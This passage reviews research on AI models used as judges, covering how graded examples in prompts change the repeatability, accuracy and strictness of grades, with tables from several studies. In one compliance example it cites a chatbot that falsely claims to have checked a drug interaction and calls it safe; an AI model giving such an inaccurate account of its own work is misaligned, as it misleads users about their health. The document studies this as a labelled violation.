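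The column for 0 repeats the result with no examples of any kind. Adding up to four graded examples made no clear difference to repeatability. It then rose from 92 answers with four examples to 137 with sixteen, and levelled off at about 70%. Each percentage has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the small changes after sixteen examples may well be due to chance.

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. GPT-4o repeated 44% of its grades on these 200 answers but 55% on the full set, and chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. If the starting point were 55%, eight examples would not have improved on it, and 128 would still have brought a clear improvement, but of 16 points instead of 27.

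The paper also reports 147 matching grades with 256 examples and 143 with 512. The 512-example result is puzzling because the paper says those prompts averaged 198,500 tokens (words or word fragments), and GPT-4o accepts only 128,000. The study's first version, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?* (2024), stopped at 128 examples, and the later version still gives 128 as the maximum. Leaving out the two larger sizes would not change any important conclusion, since agreement had already levelled off.

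### Graded and ungraded examples

In the first row of the table, each example in the prompt has a problem, an answer, and a written evaluation with a grade and a reason. Song and colleagues call this template "Many-Shot with Reference", but by "reference" they mean the evaluation, not a correct answer. The other template in the table, "Many-Shot without Reference", lists problems and answers without grades, followed by one, two or four fully graded examples.

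Adding 128 ungraded answers to one graded example left repeatability at 88, the same as with no examples. Song and colleagues conclude that repeatability depends on the number of graded examples and hardly at all on the number of ungraded answers. Prompt length does not explain the difference, since 128 ungraded answers plus four graded examples took up 40,800 tokens and 128 graded examples took up 50,700.

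The results only partly fit this conclusion. Two graded examples gave higher repeatability than four at every number of ungraded answers. With four graded examples, the number of matching grades also rose from 85 to 114 as the number of ungraded answers increased. Two graded examples produced 86 matching grades alone and 110 with one ungraded answer added, an increase that is hard to attribute to that one answer. Random variation and the slightly different wording of the two templates may both have contributed. Still, none of the mixtures came close to the 142 matches with 128 graded examples.

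A likely explanation is that GPT-4o already knew what answers to school maths problems look like, so more of them told it little. What it lacked was a rule for turning an answer into a number. The instructions do not settle whether a correct but terse solution deserves an 8, a 9 or a 10, and graded examples can make one of these much more likely than the others. If the judge gives grade g to an answer with probability p_g, two independent gradings match with probability

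R = Σ p_g²

Suppose the judge gives an answer a 9 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 10 with probability 0.2. Two gradings of that answer will match 38% of the time. If adding examples to the prompt raises the probability of a 9 to 0.8 and lowers the probabilities of an 8 and a 10 to 0.15 and 0.05, they will match 67% of the time. These rates don't depend on whether 9 is the correct grade.

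A judge can also become more repeatable by giving nearly every answer the same grade. In one run without examples, half of GPT-4o's grades were 9s. If it had assigned grades at random in the same proportions as in that run, two runs would have matched 32% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Song and colleagues also tried, gave a 10 to 1,108 of the 1,319 answers. Random grades in its proportions would match 71% of the time, as often as GPT-4o's actual grades matched with 128 examples.

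Song and colleagues preferred GPT-4o partly because its grades looked more reasonable, but they do not report the distribution of its grades when the prompt included examples. About half of the grades in a 128-example prompt were probably 9s. If the judge followed the pattern of grades in its examples, as Jain and colleagues' judge seemed to do with summaries, its grades became more repeatable partly because they depended less on the answer being graded.

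### Whether the more repeatable grades were better

GPT-4o wrote the evaluations in the examples in an earlier run without examples, and the experiment used no human grades. The examples could therefore show the judge how it usually grades, but not how a teacher would grade. If GPT-4o tends to overrate long-winded solutions, the grades for such solutions in the examples are too high as well.

Song and colleagues tested whether repeatable grading is also good grading. They showed GPT-4o two written evaluations of each answer, one produced with examples and one without, and asked which was better. They repeated the comparison with the order swapped, since judges often favor one position, and combined the results. The evaluations produced with examples won more often, and their lead grew with the number of examples.

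This test shows which evaluations GPT-4o prefers, but not whether their grades are more accurate, because a clear, detailed evaluation can still be wrong. Song and colleagues point out that the preference for evaluations written with many examples kept growing after repeatability had levelled off. GSM8K includes the correct answer to every problem, so they could have tested accuracy more directly by checking whether wrong solutions received lower grades, but they report no such check.

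They defend repeatability by arguing that grades cannot be fully accurate, because people and models are both biased. They think highly repeatable grades from the judge are enough, since earlier studies had found that GPT-4 agrees closely with people. They also suggest that examples raise repeatability by reducing the judge's biases.

However, a judge can repeat the same bias every time, for example by always picking the first text. The earlier findings about GPT-4 don't resolve the question either, because examples that change a judge's grades may also change how well those grades agree with people's.

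A judge that grades the same answer erratically cannot be very accurate. If it repeats a share R of its grades, it can match a fixed set of correct grades at most √R of the time on average. This is because the probability that it gives an answer the correct grade is at most the probability of its most common grade for that answer, and the square of that is at most the probability that two gradings agree. For GPT-4o, the limit is √0.44, or 66%, without examples and √0.71, or 84%, with 128 examples. The examples made higher accuracy possible, but a judge that repeats 71% of its grades could still get every grade wrong.

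A sampling temperature of 0, which Jain and colleagues used, would also make GPT-4o's grades almost fully repeatable, without any examples in the prompt. The most probable grade for each answer would stay the same, even where it was wrong. Song and colleagues report that LLaMA3-70B wrote its answers at a temperature of 0.7, but they don't report the temperature at which GPT-4o graded them.

Reducing random variation in a judge's gradings can make them much more accurate when the judge is right on average. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight gradings raised the accuracy of the largest of three judges from 71.7% to 81.5%, and that of the smallest from 52.3% to 71.4%. Adding one or two graded examples raised the largest judge's accuracy by only one or two points on a single grading, and changed the accuracy of the eight-grading average by at most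 half a point. Examples from an unrelated category worked about as well as examples from the same one. In that test, the examples seem to have reduced random variation without giving the judge new information about the texts, and averaging reduced that variation more effectively.

Random variation also makes experiments with examples harder to interpret. While tuning a judge for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers found that the judge's kappa with human reviewers could change by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. They tested changes one at a time and ignored small differences in kappa. A study that tests each number of examples only once could easily mistake a 0.13 change for an effect of the examples.

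### Repeatable judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the repeatability of model grades and their agreement with human grades on the same texts. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, wrote three responses to each of 100 questions about facts, instructions, maths, reasoning and writing. Nine people graded all 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded every response three times with the same written guide to the scale.

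| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean signed error (judge minus human) | +23.04 | +9.54 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 | 18.64 |

LLaMA-3-8B's three grades for a response had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points, but its average grade was 23 points too high. Averaging more gradings would have barely changed that error. Subtracting 23 points from every grade would correct the average, but the judge's low correlation with people's grades means that it also put many responses in the wrong order. On maths the correlation was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

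Disagreement among the human graders can't explain these results, because their grades had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is very high for grades out of 100. The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so using one to check the other would have overstated how well they agreed with people.

The more repeatable judge had the larger errors, but two judges are too few to suggest a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy. The difference between their correlations is also well within the margin of error. These results come from small judges grading GPT-2, so they don't show how well the strongest current models agree with people. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how AI agents learn from experience, used a grading agent that did well on both repeatability and agreement with people. It gave the same label in three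 runs on 553 of 556 checklist items and, in a separate check, matched people's labels on 97% of 732 items.

### Testing for contradictions without human grades

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test of LLM judges that avoids the expense of human grades. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question.

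Sage reports two measures. The first is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts conflict when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong, whatever the answers are like.

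The second measure therefore gives a minimum number of errors. On the harder set, where one model wrote all six answers, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of thirteen judges, would have had to change 4.1 verdicts per question to be consistent, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Most of these changes were needed because it contradicted itself on a quarter of the 15 pairs when the order was swapped, and each of those pairs needs at least one change.

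Sage gives no maximum. A judge that ranked answers by how many commas they contain would never contradict itself, so it would get a perfect score on both measures.

Feng and colleagues argue that Sage is nevertheless a good guide to accuracy. Across the thirteen judges, its two measures had Spearman correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two benchmarks that have correct labels. These correlations are useful for choosing among models, because more capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. But making one model more coherent, as adding examples to its prompt might, won't necessarily make it more accurate. When Feng and colleagues had judges write a grading guide once per question and apply it to every pair, the two measures fell by 16% and 11%. Those figures alone don't show how many more verdicts were correct.

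They also applied Sage to 20 graduate-level students on a sample of 50 questions. On the harder set, the students' verdicts conflicted on 33% of swapped pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes ordinary differences of opinion and doesn't show that one student would be less consistent than the model.

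### Later tests with dozens or hundreds of examples

Few researchers have tested as many examples as Song and colleagues. No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how agreement with people changes as the number of human-graded examples in a judge's prompt rises into the dozens or hundreds. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used up to fifteen, the number at which Song and colleagues' curve was just levelling off.

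Two projects used larger sets of human grades but did not vary their size. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers built a judge's examples from a pool of 20 human-graded samples. The judge's average alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical grades, on only ten samples. At the software company Databricks, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used about 50 labelled examples to cut a judge's error by 74% to 89% on the three qualities where it had been furthest from experts. They were testing their company's own tool, which stores material from the examples in two kinds of memory, so the result may not carry over to 50 examples pasted into a prompt.

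Experiments on other tasks suggest that adding examples could raise or lower accuracy. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), going from 128 to 1,024 random examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on two tasks (from 38% to 53% and from 37% to 42%) but lowered it on two others (from 62% to 55% and from 87% to 78%). *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that between 8 and 512 examples, accuracy rose by about 5% for GPT-5-mini and about 2% for o3-mini, although o3-mini got worse after 64.

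The length of a prompt can also reduce a judge's accuracy. *LongRM* (2025) tested models that judge answers about long documents and found that their accuracy fell sharply as the text grew towards 128,000 tokens. Those prompts were long because they included source material, which the judge had to search for the relevant passage. A judge given 128 graded examples doesn't need to find any particular one, so its accuracy may fall less.

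## Whether a judge with zero to fifteen examples can replace a human annotator

The 128 examples in Song and colleagues' prompts made GPT-4o repeat its own grades more often. But someone who wants to save money on human grading needs to know whether the grades get worse when a judge replaces one of the annotators, the people who grade or label items. Two related statistical tests address this question, and researchers have applied both to judges with and without examples in the prompt.

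Both are non-inferiority tests, which are common in drug trials. The starting assumption is that the judge is worse than a person by more than an allowance fixed in advance, and the judge passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. A pass therefore means that the judge is at most slightly worse than a person, and it may be better. A judge can fail because it is bad or because there were too few items to tell. An ordinary significance test, which starts from the assumption of no difference, is a poor way to show that a judge is as good as a person, because a small sample often reveals no difference even when there is one.

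### The first test, with four examples

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) set aside one annotator at a time and check, for each text, whether the judge's grade or that annotator's grade is closer to the remaining annotators' grades. Suppose the judge is closer on 28 of 100 texts, the annotator is closer on 32, and they tie on 40. The judge is then at least as close on 68% of texts and the annotator on 72%, so the judge is four percentage points behind.

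The allowance is 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. The judge wins against an annotator if the data rule out a deficit larger than the allowance. Its winning rate is the share of annotators it wins against, and it passes if that rate is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested four models from 2024 with no examples and with four examples. They picked the examples at random and gave each the label most annotators had chosen. Because few projects can pay for thousands of human labels, they repeatedly drew three annotators and 100 items, and averaged the results. The table shows how the average winning rate changed on the four datasets that contain model-written text.

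| What the judge grades | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.00 → 0.41 | 0.00 → 0.59 | 0.00 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.77 |
| Chatbots' emotional support for queer youth (LGBTeen) | 0.02 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.55 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| Pairs of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
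| Prompts by people and models (10k-Prompts) | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.74 |

The examples seem to have helped the judges less than Calderon and colleagues conclude. They write that nearly all the judges improved, but they also report the probability that a judge is at least as close to the other annotators as a randomly chosen annotator is. With four examples, this probability rose in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and fell in five. Outside SummEval, only two of the rises were larger than 0.04.

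The winning rate also exaggerates changes near the pass mark. GPT-4o's winning rate on LGBTeen fell from 0.55 to 0.03, but its probability of being at least as close as an annotator fell only from 0.82 to 0.75.

The gains on SummEval are large by either measure. The researchers attribute them to the examples bringing the judges' scores closer to the distribution of human scores, much as Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023. Without examples, the small Mistral 7B had the highest probability of any model on SummEval, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. A judge can evidently do fairly well on this measure by staying near the usual score. The examples also raised GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human scores from 0.49 to 0.60, so better score calibration probably explains some of the gains but not all of them.

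### Replacing one label in three

The first test only works if the same annotators label many of the items, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026 by the same three researchers and three others, presents a test without this requirement. It has five steps:

1. Draw 300 items at random from a set of 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
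2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these three labels and replace one of them with the judge's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Repeat this 300 times. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the rounds.

The allowance is 10% more disagreement, where disagreement is 1 minus alpha. In symbols, a round counts in the judge's favour if

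α_mixed > α_human − 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

On SummEval, the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, so their disagreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.04, and the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. The allowance shrinks as human annotators agree more. On Loneliness, a dataset where annotators rate the intensity of loneliness, the human alpha is 0.90 and the mixed panel needs 0.89.

The rule allows a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement, which lets the judge disagree with a person up to 15% more than two people disagree with each other. A panel of three contains three pairs of labels, and the judge is in two of them, so those two pairs account for the whole rise. The 15% figure holds if the judge uses each label as often as people do.

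The test becomes too easy to pass when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but usually passed when it was below 0.05. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets are below that threshold, all of them about generated images, web pages, speech or video.

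One image dataset has independently established correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Most grading of generated text has no such labels, so a judge that shares its annotators' mistakes can still pass.

### Pass rates with no examples and with five

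The researchers ran the test on 18 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Some models don't accept all four types of input (text, images, audio and video), so the test covered 201 pairs of model and dataset.

Judges passed in 37.3% of these pairs with no examples and in 35.3% with five examples chosen at random. Asking the judge to reason step by step instead of showing it examples also gave 35.3%. A majority vote over the three prompts did best, at 41.3%, perhaps because voting removes some random variation. Using each model's best prompt on each dataset would raise the figure to 47.3%, but part of that gain would be due to chance, because the prompts are chosen after seeing the results.

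The dataset mattered much more than the prompt. Every text judge passed on CEBaB, where the task is to infer the star rating from a restaurant review, and none passed on Loneliness.

The totals for no examples and five examples differ by only four pairs out of 201, but some models' pass rates changed more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 13 of 20 datasets (65%) to 16 (80%), while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from seven of 17 (41%) to five (29%). Of the 13 models whose results *AltRA-Test* breaks down by prompt, only Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more often with examples. Five passed less often and seven showed no change.

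Even Gemini's gain is weaker evidence than it appears, because at least one of its three extra passes came on SOMOS, where the task is to rate the quality of synthetic speech. Human annotators barely agree with each other on that task (alpha = 0.05), so a pass there means little.

Few of the datasets concern generated text. These are SummEval, MultiPref (pairs of chatbot responses) and DICES-350 (chatbot conversations that annotators rated for safety). 10k-Prompts and Persuasion mix human and machine writing. Most of the other text datasets concern human writing, with tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech.

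The table gives the mixed panel's alpha, averaged over the eleven text judges, for the three datasets of generated text and for Loneliness.

| Dataset | Human panel | Needed to pass (about) | No examples | Five examples | Judges that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2 / 8 |
| MultiPref | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2 / 8 |
| DICES-350 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 9 / 1 |
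| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 11 / 0 |

Five examples lowered agreement for most judges on summaries and chatbot responses, and raised it for most on chatbot safety. The average changes are small, but eight or nine of the eleven judges changed in the same direction. If all the judges received the same five examples, an unlucky selection could have lowered agreement for many of them at once, so this consistency is weaker evidence than the same result from eleven separate experiments.

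The fall on SummEval also conflicts with the large gains that Calderon and colleagues found on that dataset. The two studies used different models and measures. When the newer paper applied both tests to the same judges and SummEval items, six judges passed the older test and only two passed the newer one. The older test does not correct for chance agreement, so learning which scores are common helps a judge more on that test.

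A pass rate can hide large improvements. On loneliness, examples improved all eleven judges, and GPT-5.6 Terra's panel went from 0.32 to 0.59, but none came close to the 0.89 needed to pass.

The same thing happened to GPT-5.6 Luna. With examples, it passed on fewer of its 17 datasets, but the mixed panel's average alpha across them rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. Alpha rose most on datasets where Luna still failed, and fell slightly on some where it had been close to the pass mark. The lost passes matter to someone choosing a judge for one of those borderline tasks, but they don't show that examples made Luna a worse judge in general.

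### From zero to fifteen examples

The researchers varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets and settled on five. The test is decided by a statistic that shows roughly how far above or below the pass mark the mixed panel's worst result was in 95% of the rounds. In most cases this statistic changed little after three to five examples, and only four verdicts changed when the number went above five.

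The two exceptions were EPIC, an irony-detection dataset on which the results were more sensitive to the number of examples, and SOMOS, on which two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen examples. Neither dataset involves grading generated text, and human agreement is low on both, with an alpha of 0.20 on EPIC. The judge may need more examples to pick up a pattern when the annotators themselves disagree. Low agreement also makes the statistic noisier, which could produce the same variation.

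This levelling off alone does not show that five examples are enough, because verdicts change only when the statistic crosses zero. A judge far from that pass mark can improve or deteriorate considerably without changing the count.

Because the examples are chosen at random, prompts with five and ten examples differ in which examples they contain as well as how many. The choice alone can change the results, as it did for Jain and colleagues. *AltRA-Test* does not report trying several random sets at each number, so its flat curves could hide a small steady gain, and some of the bumps may come from the particular examples.

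Finally, the result applies only to randomly chosen examples. A user who picks examples to cover a specific kind of error might still benefit from a sixth or tenth example.

LangSmith, a widely used tool from LangChain, also inserts five examples into a judge's prompt by default, according to the company's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*. LangChain advises using fewer if the examples are long, to save on cost, and more if they are short.

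LangSmith takes its examples from the user's corrections. When a person changes the judge's score, the software stores the text with the corrected score and the person's explanation. If there are more corrections than the prompt needs, it samples from them at random. These examples therefore overrepresent the judge's past mistakes, whereas *AltRA-Test* sampled its examples at random from the dataset. Corrections may improve the judge's grading more than random examples do, because each one addresses a mistake it made. They could also make it overcorrect, since the prompt leaves out the many similar texts that it graded well. The experiments with random examples can't show which effect is larger.

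### Five examples in a small compliance study

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) measured agreement directly, on a much smaller scale. Four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, ran on a laptop and checked chatbot responses for compliance with European rules and security guidelines. Each model answered four yes/no questions for each of five criteria, such as transparency and data privacy, without seeing a reference answer.

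In one case, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with an anticoagulant. The chatbot replies that it has checked and that the combination is safe, which is false. Dussert labelled this response a violation on all four transparency questions, including whether it admits its limitations and whether it advises consulting a professional.

Adding five labelled examples per criterion raised agreement with Dussert's labels by 11.8 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B. Agreement fell by 0.2 points for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

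These gains are larger than any change five examples made to the overall pass rate in *AltRA-Test*, but the two figures measure different things. The gains also started from a low base. Mistral had agreed with 51.5% of the labels, so 5.1 more points would bring it to about 57% on yes/no questions, which is still far too low for checking compliance.

The evidence for the gains is also weak. The test with examples covered 44 cases and the original test covered 49, so part of the difference could come from the five missing cases. Dussert does not say where the 25 examples, five for each of five criteria, came from. If they came from the same 49 cases, at least 20 of the 44 test cases also served as examples. The judge could then have copied some of the answers, unless the prompt left out the case being graded.

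Changing the order of the four questions in the prompt, which should not affect the grades, lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement by 11.2 points, more than the examples had raised it. Dussert alone wrote the labels, so nobody knows how often a second expert would agree with them.

Qwen's result is the most instructive of the four. Its overall score hardly changed, but its agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (whether a chatbot obeys instructions that someone has slipped into its input) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. Each criterion has at most ten cases, and Dussert puts the uncertainty in a single criterion's agreement at close to 30 points either way, so the fall could be chance. The rise is harder to explain that way. A developer who used this model only to detect prompt injection might find the examples very helpful, despite their small effect on its overall score.

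## Examples that change a judge's strictness

Dussert's five examples raised a judge's agreement with human labels. The judge may have become better at telling compliant responses from violations, or it may have flagged more responses without getting any better at telling them apart. Flagging more can raise agreement if the judge had been missing too many violations. Counting missed violations and false alarms separately can show which change occurred, because a single agreement figure combines both kinds of error.

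### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a judge's task is to flag bad texts. Its hit rate H is the share of bad texts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of good texts that it flags. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint signals, turns these rates into two other numbers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

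d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. The theory assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence that the text is bad, and that the judge flags the text when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average good text and the average bad text. The threshold c is 0 when it lies halfway between them, and a positive c means a lenient judge, which flags a text only on a lot of evidence.

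The table shows a judge that grades 100 bad and 100 good texts, and two ways in which examples might change its verdicts.

| | Bad texts flagged | Good texts flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Examples make it stricter | 84 | 16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Examples make it more sensitive | 84 | 2 | 91% | 3.05 | 0.53 |

The stricter judge gains ten points of accuracy, although it distinguishes good texts from bad ones no better than before. Its accuracy is now 84%, the highest that any threshold can give with a d′ of 2 and equal numbers of good and bad texts.

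A stricter threshold can also increase the total number of errors. If only 50 of 1,000 texts are bad, the lenient judge misses 25 of them and wrongly flags 19 good texts, for 44 errors. The stricter judge misses only 8 but wrongly flags 152, for 160 errors. Examples that improve a judge on a test set with many bad texts could therefore make it less accurate in everyday use, where bad texts may be rare.

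The formulas also assume that the evidence varies by the same amount among good texts as among bad ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses signal detection theory to measure a language model's performance, not to describe how the model works, and the numbers here are best read the same way.

Dong and colleagues studied models that decide whether to use a tool, not judges, but their results show why it matters to separate a model's threshold from its sensitivity. On one test, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (65% and 64%, giving equal weight to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't). Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues also retrained four models, which moved their thresholds without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy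 rose where a model had been too reluctant to use the tool, and mostly fell or stayed the same where it had been too ready to use it. If examples affect judges in the same way, they should help most where a judge's threshold was badly wrong.

### Four examples in a human-rights test

For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions designed to test their respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and two annotators labelled the answers. One question was whether police should patrol certain neighborhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots said yes, and the annotators labelled those answers "misaligned", meaning that they conflict with the Declaration. Fanar, a chatbot developed in Qatar, also said yes but warned against racial profiling, and the annotators labelled its answer "partially aligned". A grader must decide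 how much such a warning counts.

The researchers then had four models from the same families act as judges. The judges saw no reference answer. They labelled each answer aligned or misaligned and rated it from 1 to 9. One prompt named the main human-rights principles and gave rules for applying them. Another added four labelled examples to the same instructions, a clear case and a borderline case each of aligned and misaligned answers. Comparing these two prompts therefore shows the effect of the examples.

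The table gives rates calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts, and lists the rate for no examples first. It leaves out partially aligned answers.

| Judge | Violations flagged | Compliant answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.72 → 1.81 | 1.51 → 1.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.49 → 2.50 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
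| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.30 → 2.28 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.28 → 2.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |

Fanar was by far the most lenient judge, and it changed the most. It caught 110 of 428 violations without the examples and 185 of 409 with them, which is still less than half. With the examples, it also wrongly flagged 48 compliant answers, up from 16.

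Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples changed the judges' thresholds rather than their ability to detect violations. The calculated values support this for Fanar. Its d′ rose by 0.09, less than the standard error of about 0.14, while its c fell by 0.49, about seven times its standard error. Fanar's accuracy still rose, from 85% to 88%, because its old threshold had been so lenient.

The other three judges became slightly more lenient. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini and Grok. Gemini may have become a little more sensitive, since it wrongly flagged 50 fewer compliant answers and missed only eight more violations. Grok made slightly more errors with the examples (393) than without them (382).

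Fanar's safety filter rejected many of the requests, so Fanar judged only about four in ten violations, and not exactly the same ones with each prompt. The missing cases can't easily explain the change, because even if Fanar had missed all 19 violations that dropped out and judged the rest as before, its hit rate would have risen only from 26% to 27%. The filter may also have removed the most blatant violations, which would make Fanar look less sensitive than it is.

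The other weakness is the assumption that the evidence is equally spread out for violations and compliant answers. If it is more spread out for violations, the same rates could hide a change in sensitivity. A better test would take Fanar's 1-to-9 ratings without examples and check whether any cut-off between "aligned" and "misaligned" catches 45% of violations with 3% false alarms. If one does, changing the cut-off could have achieved the same result as adding examples. However, most of Fanar's ratings without examples were 3s, which leaves few useful cut-offs to try.

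Raad and colleagues also examined how the judges labeled 711 partially aligned answers, for which neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" is correct. They scored each judge by subtracting the percentage of these answers it called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned, so a positive score means the judge is lenient.

| Judge | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar-C-2-27B | +81.6 | +52.2 |
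| Grok 4.1 Fast | +5.8 | +17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −10.0 | −6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −24.6 | −17.9 |

Fanar passed 91% of these answers without examples and 76% with them. The researchers write that the examples moderated the extremes. This is true of Fanar and GPT-4o-mini, but Grok started close to neutral and moved away from it. The order of the four judges stayed the same, and the differences between them remained much larger than most of the changes the examples produced.

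The researchers suggest that the other three judges changed little because they already had enough knowledge of human rights. Alternatively, training may have fixed their thresholds too firmly for four examples to shift. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges that decide whether a user's request is safe. Explaining unfamiliar slang or recent events in the prompt improved the judges' verdicts. But when the prompt defined safety in a way that conflicted with their training, their verdicts mostly still followed the training. Alloula and colleagues changed definitions rather than examples, so their result doesn't establish why the three human-rights judges changed little, but it suggests that an example may inform a judge about the text without changing how strict the judge is.

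### Ten models and three levels of prompt detail

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten newer models with three levels of prompt detail. The base prompt stated the task and, for ratings, the scale. The short prompt added more detailed instructions and a few examples, three for ratings or four for right/wrong verdicts. The long prompt added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples, 14 of them for right/wrong verdicts.

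The judges rated how toxic 521 sentences were and how positive or negative another 501 were, without reference answers. The researchers compared the toxicity ratings with the average ratings of 15 people and the sentiment ratings with those of 10. The examples were sentences on which the human raters had largely agreed, with scores near the marked points of the scale.

| Measure | Base prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt |
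|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha with people | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error (1–7 scale) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment, mean absolute error (1–7 scale) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

For sentiment, alpha stayed at about 0.963 whatever the prompt. For toxicity, most of the gain came with the long prompt.

Part of the gain was a change in strictness. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as much too toxic, probably because 0 looked like "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale, and detailed prompts reduced this error. On the other three scales, the judges' average ratings were off by 0.14 points with the base prompt, 0.10 with the short one and 0.11 with the long one. Going from the short prompt to the long one barely changed this average error, but it cut the typical error on a single sentence from 0.64 to 0.50 over all four scales.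 Shifting every rating by the same amount would not do that. The long prompt may have helped the judges tell degrees of toxicity apart, or led them to use the middle of the scale as people do.

For the right/wrong verdicts, the judges marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard exam questions. The judges had the answer key, so the results are evidence about strictness but not about reference-free grading. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts. The numbers of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers are calculated from the error counts and percentages in the paper.

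| Prompt | Examples | Accuracy | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Share of errors wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 4 | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 14 | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Many judges start out lenient. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had older models grade trivia answers, also giving them the correct answers. They estimated how often each judge marks an answer correct when it isn't just giving the right verdict. The estimate was between 69% and 99% for seven of the eight models whose figures they list.

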